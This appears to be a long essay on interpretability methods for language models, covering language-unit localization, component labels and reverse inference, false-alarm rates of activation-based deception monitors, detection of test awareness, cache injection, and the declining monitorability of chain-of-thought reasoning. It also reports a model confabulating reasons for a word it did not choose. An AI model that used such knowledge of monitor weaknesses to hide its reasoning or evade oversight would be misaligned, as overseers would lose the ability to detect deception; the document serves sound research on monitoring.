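AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, adapted the scanner experiment that compares sentences with nonsense. They gave language models 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the activations at the output of each layer. They called the 1% of units that responded most selectively to sentences the model's language units. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 units per layer has 131,072 units, of which about 1,311 would be language units.

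Like the original experiment, the comparison relies on pure insertion. Sentences also differ from non-words in several ways at once, since they have both real words and grammar. AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore tested the selected units on new material that varied the two separately:

| | Grammatical structure | No grammatical structure |
|---|---|---|
| **Real words** | Sentences | Scrambled words |
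| **Made-up words** | Nonsense with normal grammar | Scrambled nonsense |

The human brain's language areas respond most to sentences, less to scrambled words or grammatical nonsense, and least to scrambled nonsense. The models' language units showed a similar pattern, but randomly chosen units did not. The language units also responded less to arithmetic and computer code than to sentences.

The researchers then removed the units by setting them to zero. With 1% of its language units gone, one model completed "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". When they removed the same number of random units, it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". They also removed 0.125% of the units (about 164 in the example above) across ten models and measured scores on three sets of language tests. Removing language units lowered the scores by 0.8 standard deviations, while removing random units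 lowered them by 0.1.

These results are impressive for such a simple way of choosing units, and they show much more than the prompt contrast could. But they only show that the selected group includes something the model needs, not that every unit in the group is a component. In the toy network, the contrast would select h₁ and h₂, and removing both would reduce the output to zero, although h₂ contributes nothing. Setting units to zero may also cause some of the damage itself.

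It is also hard to say what the language units are for. People with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic, which is good evidence that those areas are specialized. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that the same test isn't possible in a language model, because without its language units the model can't understand any question in words, including one about arithmetic.

The method did less well with other abilities. When AlKhamissi and colleagues used similar contrasts to look for units specialized for reasoning or for understanding what other people believe, they found them in only a few models. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) followed this up in 16 models with 3 billion to 90 billion weights, five of which could also process images. To find units for understanding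 beliefs, the researchers compared ten stories about a person with a false belief with ten about an outdated photograph or map. For mathematics, they compared hard arithmetic problems with easy ones.

The researchers removed the 1% of units that were most active by this measure, and compared the effect on test scores with that of removing the least active 1% or a random 1%. Removing the most active units did not lower scores significantly more than removing the others. On one set of mathematics problems, removing the least active units lowered scores significantly more than removing either the most active or the random units. On all three tests of understanding beliefs, removing the units selected for mathematics lowered scores more than removing the units selected for beliefs.

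One possible explanation is that the least active units include some like h₃, which the model needs but the contrast doesn't reveal. Another is that "least active" includes units with large negative values, in which case setting them to zero is a big change, and its size may account for the damage. Twenty stories are also very few for choosing among more than a hundred thousand units, so some of the selected units probably stood out by chance. And telling hard sums from easy ones may have little to do with the algebra and geometry on the tests. Whatever the explanation, the success with sentences doesn't carry over to every contrast that works in a brain scanner.

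### What a prompt contrast is evidence for

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about networks using Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder. In their example, researchers want to know whether the activations h at some layer cause a model to refuse harmful requests.

| Rung | Question | What it takes to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations predict refusal? | Finding that P(y \| h) differs from P(y) |
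| Intervention | Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Comparing P(y \| do(h = h′)) with P(y) |
| Counterfactual | Would changing them have made the model refuse *this* request? | Knowing what would have happened on the same prompt |

In a prompt contrast, the researcher intervenes on the prompt, so the experiment can test the prompt's effect on the activations. But it shows only an association between the activations and the output, because the researcher hasn't set the activations directly. The same was true of tapping the worm and recording from its neuron.

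Researchers often claim more than this when they describe their results. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that readers could take about half to assert more than the evidence supports. For example, researchers may write that a component "encodes" a concept when their experiment found only that the concept can be predicted from the component's activity. The estimate is rough because it depends on matching ordinary verbs to rungs, and some writers may use "encodes" in a weaker sense.

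Millière and Buckner adopt three conditions for saying that a pattern of activity represents something: it must carry information about that thing, affect the model's behavior in a way that suits the task, and be able to misrepresent the thing. Decoding and comparing activity across prompts can establish only the first condition, which is why Millière and Buckner favor methods such as patching.

Patching also has a limit. Joshi and colleagues point out that even if changing some components is enough to change the output, the model may not need those components, since others may be able to do the same job. The backup name movers are a clear example.

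Joshi and colleagues also say that counterfactual claims remain largely unverifiable without carefully controlled data. That seems too pessimistic about a single forward pass. A researcher can run a language model on exactly the same prompt with one head changed and see what the model would have done, whereas nobody can return a brain to the moment before a person answered and silence one area. It remains uncertain whether the change altered only the intended concept, and whether the same head would matter on another prompt.

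## Inferring what a language model is doing from its active components

When a component labeled "deception" becomes active while a language model answers a customer, its activity is good evidence that the model is deceiving the customer only if deception and the component's activity reliably go together. Whether they do depends largely on where the label came from. Inferring fear from an active amygdala likewise requires a reliable link between fear and amygdala activity.

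### How a component gets its label

An active component may be one of the language model's neurons or a learned feature. Researchers usually find learned features by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's activations by adding together a few patterns from a large dictionary. Anthropic (2023) turned to such features because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image classifier responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

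As Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out, training rewards a sparse autoencoder only for rebuilding activations accurately, whether or not its features mean anything to a person. Someone has to label them afterward, and the procedure is much the same as for neurons:

1. Run the model on a large collection of texts and record how active the component is on each.
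2. Pick out the texts on which it is most active.
3. Have a person or another language model describe what those texts share. The description becomes the label.
4. When the component is active on a new text, conclude that the label applies there too.

The last step is a reverse inference, and the first three steps support it less than they seem to. Reading the top texts gives an idea of how often strong activity goes with deception, which is the right thing to estimate. But the estimate holds only for the strongest activity in that collection, and people later apply the label to weaker activity and other texts.

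Researchers can test a component's label by checking how well it predicts the component's activity on further texts. Šekrst and Geld note that this test can't distinguish a label that captures what the component does from one that captures something correlated with it. A label based on a correlation may stop predicting the component's activity when the texts change.

### Counting false alarms

Suppose that a deception feature is active on 90% of deceptive texts and 5% of others, and that 1% of texts are deceptive. Out of 10,000 texts, we should expect:

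| | Deceptive texts | Other texts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Feature not active | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

The chance that an active feature marks deception is 90/585, or about 15%. If the feature were active on only 0.1% of the non-deceptive texts, there would be about 10 false alarms instead of 495, and the chance would rise to about 90%. Detecting more of the deceptive texts would help much less. If the feature were active on all of them, but still on 5% of the others, the chance would be only about 17%.

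The Bayes factor in the first case is 0.90/0.05 = 18, which counts as strong evidence by the convention Poldrack's readers would use. Most alarms are still false because deception was rare to begin with. The next table gives the chance that an alarm is correct for other rates of deception.

| Share of texts that are deceptive | 5% false-alarm rate | 0.1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 99.9% |
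| 1 in 100 | 15% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 8% |

Researchers often test a feature on equal numbers of deceptive and honest texts, as in the first row, where both versions look excellent. Telling the two versions apart takes many honest texts. If a feature stays inactive on all n honest texts, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence), so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest texts with no false alarms.

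A deception feature could also respond to text about deception when the model isn't deceiving anyone. For example, it might be active while the model accurately summarizes a crime novel or an honest article about fraud.

### A neuron whose meaning changed with the texts

Labels can depend heavily on the collection of texts, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found with an early language model. BERT's last layer represents a sentence as 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. For each neuron, they looked at the ten sentences with the highest activations in a collection. These are the patterns their examples suggest for neuron 221:

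| Source of the sentences | What the top sentences had in common |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | They ask what a song means |
| Wikipedia passages | They begin with a date and report an event |
| Novels | A character takes out an object, such as a business card |

Neuron 221 was typical. Across four collections totaling 624,712 sentences, the neurons examined had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. Both labelers saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences for neurons and in 82% of the sets for randomly chosen combinations of neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of ten sentences picked at random. A clear pattern is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit.

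Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT arranges sentences. It gives similar sentences similar numbers, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region, so the sentences at the far end of a given direction differ from one collection to another. Some people see patterns more readily than others. One labeler reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets.

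Ranking the sentences may have made the problem look worse than a fixed activation threshold would have. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared collections in pairs, the activations of the two top tens overlapped in only 38% of cases. A sentence could therefore be in the top ten for novels with an activation that would be unremarkable on Quora. They also found that the frequency of some words rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation in all four collections, so some meanings carried over.

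They advised testing labels on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used a more varied collection of texts, but acknowledged that the illusion could remain if a neuron's strongest activations all came from one kind of text. A false-alarm rate therefore depends on both the component and the collection of texts. For example, "songs" might be a good label for strong activity in neuron 221 on Quora but a bad one on Wikipedia.

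### How selective neurons are

Newer work suggests that neurons are much more selective than most researchers thought. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, treating a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% remain unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

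Cammarata thinks that many apparently unrelated responses come from how neurons develop during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on how one counts weak activations. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata counts these as related, which seems fair, but a monitor that reported "Titanic" whenever the neuron was active would raise false alarms for steam engines. The estimate concerns how many functions a neuron has, and a neuron with one function can still have a high false-alarm rate.

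A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to measuring false alarms. It used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Given a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, when the alternative was random text. This accuracy reflects both false alarms, where the neuron is active but the description doesn't fit, and the opposite error, where the description fits but the neuron is inactive. Random text is also an easy comparison, since it rarely includes near misses such as the honest article about fraud.

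Tigges and colleagues also found that the strongest activations are the easiest to describe and have the most effect on the model's predictions. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of these neuron activations in each forward pass increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. This is a good reason for a monitor to ignore weak activity, although a higher threshold will miss more real cases.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November 2026, Shone and Dunlap measured what a neuron contributes to the output. An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the model's running calculation. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

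One neuron in the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention "John". The neuron's contribution is simple, but an observer couldn't tell from its activity whether the prompt was about passwords or the Bible.

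Labels based on a neuron's contribution should be less vulnerable to the BERT illusion, because the fixed list of numbers behind that contribution doesn't depend on which texts a researcher collects. These labels are also closer to describing what the neuron *does*, though later layers may use the same contribution in different ways.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text. This bears more directly on false alarms, because a good detector must also avoid flagging harmless text. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples, so a company with enough labeled examples should probably train a classifier.

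Learned features may not be much more selective than neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders, which imitate a block of neurons using a small number of active features. Many of these features were essentially single neurons, and the rest varied between training runs. The strongest neuron activations were about as interpretable as the learned features.

### Translating activations into English

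Some newer tools describe an activation in sentences instead of giving each component a label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two modified copies of a language model to work together. The first, the verbalizer, turns the list of activations at one token, h, into a short English description. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activations. Its attempt is ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h, and the researchers measure success as

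FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where E means the average over many activations and h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing h̄, and a score of 1 is perfect. Three Claude models reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker, so the researchers looked for, and found, training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. The researchers used a reverse inference to find a hypothesis and then checked it another way, as Calzavarini and Cevolani recommend for brain scans.

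Individual claims are much less reliable. For example, a description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text didn't include. Claims were more often true if they were about a text's general theme rather than specific details, or if they recurred at several nearby tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims were common and stayed about as common throughout training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased during standard training, even as the descriptions became better at predicting what the model would do. Chen's alternative method kept most of that improvement while limiting the growth in unsupported details.

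Šekrst and Geld think the training goal is the problem, because a description can identify an activation without correctly explaining it. They imagine a description with two parts: the activation occurs on words like "sorry", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part might be enough for the reconstructor. The second could then be false without lowering the score, as long as its wording doesn't move ĥ away from h.

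Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested one publicly available autoencoder for this weakness, using the autoencoder's own reconstructor to rank descriptions. The reconstructor ranked the correct description above descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative differed from the correct description by a single false claim, it ranked the correct one higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, this is hard to distinguish from chance. The false claims were about the conversation, so anyone could check them by reading it. Claims about what the model intends are probably harder to check.

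Fraser-Taliente and colleagues estimated the rate of false alarms for one use, finding out whether a model suspects that someone is testing it. They generated descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description indicated such a suspicion. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations (4%). Both were about designing tests, so the descriptions probably reflected the topic.

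With 50 conversations, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Checking many tokens also creates more chances for error. If each description had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 descriptions would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. Errors at nearby tokens probably aren't independent, but a low rate per token can still become a high rate per conversation.

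The researchers could not observe the model's actual suspicion, so they checked whether their measure of it changed when it should. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. More realistic prompts generally produced the same number of flags or fewer. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation tracking how artificial a prompt looks would behave the same way. The results do show that something inside the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use, which is useful even if "suspicion" is the wrong name for it.

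In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that Anthropic is investing in such tools because reading what models write may reveal less about what they are doing as they solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

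An unreliable monitor can still be worth running if something else checks its alarms. In the earlier example, an alarm from the feature with a 5% false-alarm rate was right 15% of the time. If a second check has the same Bayes factor of 18 and makes independent errors, an alarm it confirms is right about 77% of the time. But a second tool that reads the same activations may make the same mistakes, and would then add much less.

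### Every unit, but not every input

With a language model, unlike a brain, researchers can record every unit on millions of texts and count the false alarms at any threshold. They can also test whether a component contributes to the answer. In a 2025 experiment that Šekrst and Geld describe, researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A "Texas" feature became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with a "California" feature, the model answered "Sacramento". This result supports the "Texas" label much better than a list of the texts that activate the feature most. The experiment doesn't measure how often the feature is active when Texas is irrelevant, so researchers still have to count false alarms.

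The harder problem is deciding which texts to count. Hutzler's defense of reverse inference depends on restricting it to one task at a time, which neuroscientists can do because they choose the tasks in their experiments, but language model users can type almost anything. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the studies by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues, points out that people wanted interpretability partly because models can behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations. A false-alarm rate measured on a million ordinary web pages may be precise but wrong for those situations.

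A company could follow Hutzler and measure false alarms separately for each use, such as coding or customer service, and measure them again when the model or its users change. Missed cases are harder to measure, because doing so requires examples in which the model is already known to be deceiving. Šekrst and Geld note that researchers mostly get these examples by training a model to hide something. A feature that is active in 90% of them might be active much less often when a model deceives for some other reason.

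## How a language model's output acts on its later computation

A language model's output comes last in a single forward pass, so it can't affect the activity that produced it. But a model usually writes many tokens, and each becomes part of the input for the next, so what the model writes affects what its components do later. This looks more like a whole changing its own parts than anything within one pass does, and researchers can study it closely because they can change the text partway through.

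### The generation loop

Let h₀ be the activations that the model computes while it reads the prompt, y₁ the first token it writes, h₁ the activations it computes when it reads y₁ back, and so on. Each round of the loop has two steps:

yₜ₊₁ ~ P(hₜ)

hₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ₊₁, h₀, …, hₜ)

In the first step, the activations determine a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. In the second, the model reads that token and computes new activations, which also depend on the earlier ones. The fixed weights determine P and F. Written out over time, the loop is a chain:

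h₀ → y₁ → h₁ → y₂ → h₂ → …

A model's activity causes its output, which then causes later activity, so the causation is not circular. Attention never carries information from later tokens to earlier ones, so reading y₁ does not change h₀. The loop between membrane voltage and ion channels also avoids circularity because each affects the other at a later time.

The draw usually involves chance. The software divides each token's score zᵢ by a number T, called the temperature, and computes

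P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A token that scores 1 higher than another is 2.7 times as likely at a temperature of 1, and 5.3 times as likely at 0.6. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token. At other temperatures, the same activations can lead to different tokens, which makes ordinary sampling a kind of randomized experiment on the model's output. For example, a model starting a story might give "dog" a probability of 60% and "cat" 40%. If one run draws "dog" and another draws "cat", the network was in the same state before both draws, so any systematic difference in how the stories continue is due to which animal was drawn.

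### Replacing a token

Researchers can also choose the token themselves. They can wait until the software draws "dog", replace it with "cat", and let the model continue. This is close to an ideal intervention on y₁ because it overrides the draw, affects later activity only through the token that the model reads back, and leaves the activity that produced "dog" unchanged.

When a language model generates text in a loop, each token is distinct from the activity that produced it and can affect the activity that follows. Researchers can therefore replace a token without changing the earlier activity. They can also overwrite the output of a single forward pass, but every component in that pass has already run, so the change can't affect any of them. Nobody could intervene on Hal's tennis in the way researchers replace a token, because stopping him from playing means changing what some of his parts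 are doing.

A replaced token can have side effects if the model detects the replacement. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues investigate whether models can detect when someone has inserted or edited text in their earlier messages. If a model can, "cat" might affect the rest of the story both through its meaning and because it seems out of place. The replacement would still cause both effects, but a researcher interested in the word's meaning would have to separate them.

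### Text and stored states

The model's activity at one step (h₀) can affect its later activity (h₁) by two routes. One goes through the new token in the text (h₀ → y₁ → h₁), and the other bypasses that token (h₀ → h₁). The second route runs through attention. For every token, each attention head computes a key, which helps determine how much later tokens draw on that token, and a value, which is the information they receive. The software stores the keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

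Unless a researcher changes the cache directly, the text completely determines it. If someone deleted the cache and ran the model over the whole text again, the model would compute the same keys and values, apart from rounding errors.

The two routes also enter the network at different layers. In a standard transformer, a layer can read only the keys and values that the same layer stored for earlier tokens. A result that first appears in layer 48 of a 64-layer model can therefore reach later tokens through the cache only at layer 49 and above. If the model writes the result down, the next pass takes it in at the first layer, and all 64 layers can work on it. This is one reason writing out intermediate steps helps models solve hard problems.

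Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, changed the cache while keeping the text fixed. They used a 64-layer Qwen model and a conversation whose first message and reply they had written in advance. To represent a concept such as death, they compared the model's activations on prompts that mentioned the concept with its activations on neutral ones. Then they ran this procedure:

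1. Add the concept's pattern to the activations in layers 21 to 42 while the model reads the first message and reply, and store the resulting keys and values.
2. Stop adding the pattern.
3. Ask the model whether someone injected a concept earlier, and measure the probability that it answers "yes".

The text was the same with and without the injection, so the model couldn't find the answer there. When the question came with a document explaining how a model might detect such changes, the injection raised the probability of "yes" from 0.8% to 39.9%. Without the document, the probability rose only from 0.2% to 0.3%.

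Perhaps the injection just made the model more likely to agree with anything. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues therefore asked other questions as well.

| Kind of question | Example | Largest change in the probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| About the injection | Whether someone injected a concept | 39.1 percentage points |
| With an obvious answer | "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" | Less than 0.2 points |
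| With no correct answer | "Does pineapple belong on pizza?" | 8.0 points |
| That people often get wrong | "Do snakes have eyelids?" | 25.8 points |

The last row is a problem for the claim that the model detects the injection, and with some prompts the answers to these confusing questions shifted more than the answer to the question about the injection. Better evidence comes from asking the model *which* of nine concepts was present. With the most favorable prompt, the model's internal activity identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". It carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17.

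The experiment shows that the cache matters, even if it doesn't demonstrate introspection. The text was the same, so even a changed answer about snakes must come from the stored states. The effect was also larger inside the network than in its answers. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the model's final readout step to earlier layers, the probability of "yes" approached 100% around layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

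The explanatory document helped a larger Qwen model even more, but it lowered a Llama model's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. The injected states were artificial, because that text would never normally produce them. The experiment shows that the cache can carry an influence that the text doesn't, but not how much a model relies on this route in ordinary use.

### Words the model did not choose

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed both the text and the stored states in one experiment. Lindsey asked Claude models to read a sentence and name the word that came to mind. Lindsey then replaced the answer with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically said it was an accident.

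A model could work this out by rereading the sentence and recomputing what it would have said, or by using stored activity from before the answer, which included a prediction of the next word. To find out whether the earlier activity mattered, Lindsey added the pattern for "bread" to the activations on the sentence, before the forced word. Claude Opus 4.1 then sometimes accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for saying it.

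Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and forced words with no injection, with the forced word's pattern injected, and with another word's pattern injected. Lindsey measured how often the model called its answer an accident. Injecting the forced word's pattern significantly reduced this rate, but only in a range of layers centered slightly past the middle of the network. Injecting it after the forced word, while the model read the question about its answer, had no similar effect.

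The timing control rules out the possibility that any extra activity about bread makes the model accept the word, but it doesn't settle which of the two methods the model uses. The injected pattern might make the sentence seem related to bread, and a model that computed its answer afresh would then also find "bread" a reasonable thing to have said. Lindsey checked whether the model could still copy out the sentence correctly, but a model could do that and still treat the sentence as related to bread.

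Either way, the experiment shows both routes. The forced word affects the model's later answer, since the model would otherwise have nothing to disown, but the activity before that word also affects it. The same word in the same text can therefore have different effects, depending on what the cache contains.

### Sentences that redirect the reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured how much each sentence of this reasoning affects the final answer. They used a 48-layer model and ten mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, giving 20 solutions that averaged 144 sentences.

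For each sentence, the researchers had the model continue the text 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote a replacement. Of these later 100, they kept only the continuations in which the replacement had a different meaning. Because the model wrote the replacements itself, they were less likely to look out of place than a word chosen by a researcher.

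They then compared the two sets of final answers. If p(a) is the share of continuations that reach answer a without the original sentence, and q(a) is the share with it, the sentence's importance is

D = Σ p(a) · ln[p(a)/q(a)]

Suppose the answers split evenly between 19 and 20 without the sentence, but 90% are 19 with it. Then D = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. If the sentence made no difference to the answers, D would be 0.

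Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more effect than sentences that carried out calculations, even though calculations were the most common. Under an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, calculations instead produce the biggest changes. Bogdan and colleagues explain that a calculation may be needed for the answer but already settled by an earlier plan. If the model is going to do the calculation anyway, removing one statement of it changes little.

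In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because each 6 corresponds to four binary digits except the first, which is 110 with no leading zero. The model was initially on course to answer 20, the result of counting four digits for every 6, and its chance of reaching the right answer fell from the sixth sentence to the twelfth. In the thirteenth sentence it introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and its chance of success rose sharply. Much later, it wrote that its two methods disagreed and explained why.

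Bogdan and colleagues also found that some attention heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly ones that plan, express doubt or check a result. Switching these heads off reduced the model's accuracy more than switching off random heads. In another test, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the probabilities of later tokens changed. This should isolate the sentence's direct effects, whereas resampling also measures effects that pass through other sentences.

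The two measures were positively correlated in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because the measures capture different things, and blocking attention also puts the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. The main finding about plans rests mostly on the resampling, which doesn't have this problem, though 20 solutions to ten problems are a small sample.

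Resampling can also underestimate a sentence's effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that a model often writes the same idea again later, so removing it once may not remove it from the reasoning. The idea can return because the prompt and the earlier reasoning that led to it are still there. The researchers therefore count how many interventions it takes to keep an idea from coming back, and measure the effect on the answer when the idea is missing throughout. GPT-2's backup name movers pose a similar problem, but there the backup is another head rather than a later sentence.

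### Reasoning that never becomes text

The effect of the text on later computation is becoming less complete as a record of how models reach their answers, because models can do more without writing anything down. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues at OpenAI, studied how well models reason when they can't write out their steps. They found that this ability improves as a model's perplexity falls before any further training. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

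perplexity = exp[−(1/N) · Σ ln p(tokenᵢ)]

where N is the number of tokens and p(tokenᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8.

Since developers train models to predict text well, ordinary progress seems to bring more unwritten reasoning. draganover (2026) collects further evidence of this relationship in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer. A looped transformer runs some of its layers more than once in a pass, so a result from a later layer can go back to an earlier one without first becoming a token. This removes part of the advantage of writing the result down.

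The OpenAI study also found that some kinds of training can increase models' control over the content of their written reasoning. It treats both abilities as imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but concludes that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

These findings measure what models can do without text, not how much they do without it when they are free to write. A model might be able to solve an easy problem without writing anything and still depend on its written steps for a hard one. Resampling the written steps tests this dependence more directly. If changing them never affects the answer, either the model isn't using them or it can do without them.

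### Whether the whole acts on its parts

A token that a model wrote can change the activity of one of its attention heads. Whether this means that the model's behavior has changed one of its parts depends partly on what the whole is. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish a language model, which is the network alone, from a system, which includes the model and software for choosing tokens. They hold that "only systems behave." The answer also depends on how much of the writing counts as the behavior.

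| What counts as the behavior | If the whole is the network alone | If the whole includes the sampling loop |
|---|---|---|
| Writing one token | The token leaves the network and returns as an input | An earlier act of the system affects its parts later |
| Writing the text so far | The text is a longer input of the same kind | An earlier stage of the system's activity affects its parts later |
| Writing the whole response | The response isn't finished yet, so it can't affect the head | The head's activity is part of writing the response, so the two aren't distinct |

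On the narrower reading, there is no causation from whole to part. The network produces probabilities, other software uses them to pick a token, and the token then acts on the network from outside, as a shopping list affects the person who wrote it.

On the wider reading, the system is still writing its response when it reads the token back. The system as a whole wrote the token, since no single head could have, and writing it affects what a particular head does next. Krickel's account allows this kind of influence. The case is clearer than the mouse's left turn because researchers can change the token without changing any of the earlier activity.

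Craver and Bechtel could accept the wider reading without accepting that the whole causes changes in its parts. If the system includes the sampling loop, it also includes the memory where the software stores the text. Storing a token there changes one part of the system, and that change causes a change in another part, the head. Their analysis of Hal's muscle cells therefore applies here too.

Suppose the software would have drawn "dog", but a researcher inserts that word before the software draws it. The next pass starts from the same token and cached states either way, so every activation in it is the same, including the head's. The system's earlier activity is still a cause when it does produce the word, just as a thrown ball can break a window even though a falling branch could have broken it in the same way. But that activity affects the next pass only through the token and the cache.

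What belongs in an explanation does depend on which system is treated as the whole. The written decision to convert 66666 to decimal came between the prompt and the correct answer, and changing it changed how often the model got the answer right. By the standard of causal betweenness, that sentence is a component of the mechanism by which the larger system solved the problem. It isn't a component of the network, for the same reason that a computer bridging a gap in a worm's nervous system wouldn't be part of the worm. Someone who studied only the network's heads and neurons could explain how it responds to the sentence, but would have to treat the sentence as given.

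## Whether training lets behavior change a network's weights

A token that a model writes can affect its later activations but does not change its weights. During training, software scores what a network does and adjusts the weights to improve the score, so the network's behavior can seem to change the network's parts.

### One training step

Training repeats a short procedure many times:

1. The network turns an input x into an output y.
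2. A formula compares y with a target t and gives a number, the loss L, which is higher when the output is worse. A simple choice is L = ½(y − t)².
3. The training software computes the gradient, which consists of one number for each weight w, ∂L/∂w. This is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly.
4. A program called the optimizer changes every weight a little to lower the loss. In the simplest version, it subtracts η · ∂L/∂w from each weight, where η is a small number that the developers choose.

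The gradient for each weight is a product of two terms:

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂y · ∂y/∂w

The term ∂L/∂y is the error, which for the simple loss above equals y − t and so depends only on the output and the target. The term ∂y/∂w is the sensitivity, or how much the output would change if the weight did. It depends on the network's other weights and on its activations. A training step therefore uses information about both the network's behavior and how the network is built.

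### Campbell's termites

In *‘Downward Causation’ in Hierarchically Organised Biological Systems* (1974), the psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar argument about evolution. A worker termite's jaw is a lever, and its muscles attach in the right places to apply the most force at a certain distance from the joint. The immediate causes run upward, from DNA to proteins to the jaw. But Campbell thought we also need the law of the lever to explain why termites have the DNA they do. Termites with effective jaws left more offspring, so their DNA spread. Campbell concluded that lower-level processes are "restrained by and act in conformity to the laws of the higher levels".

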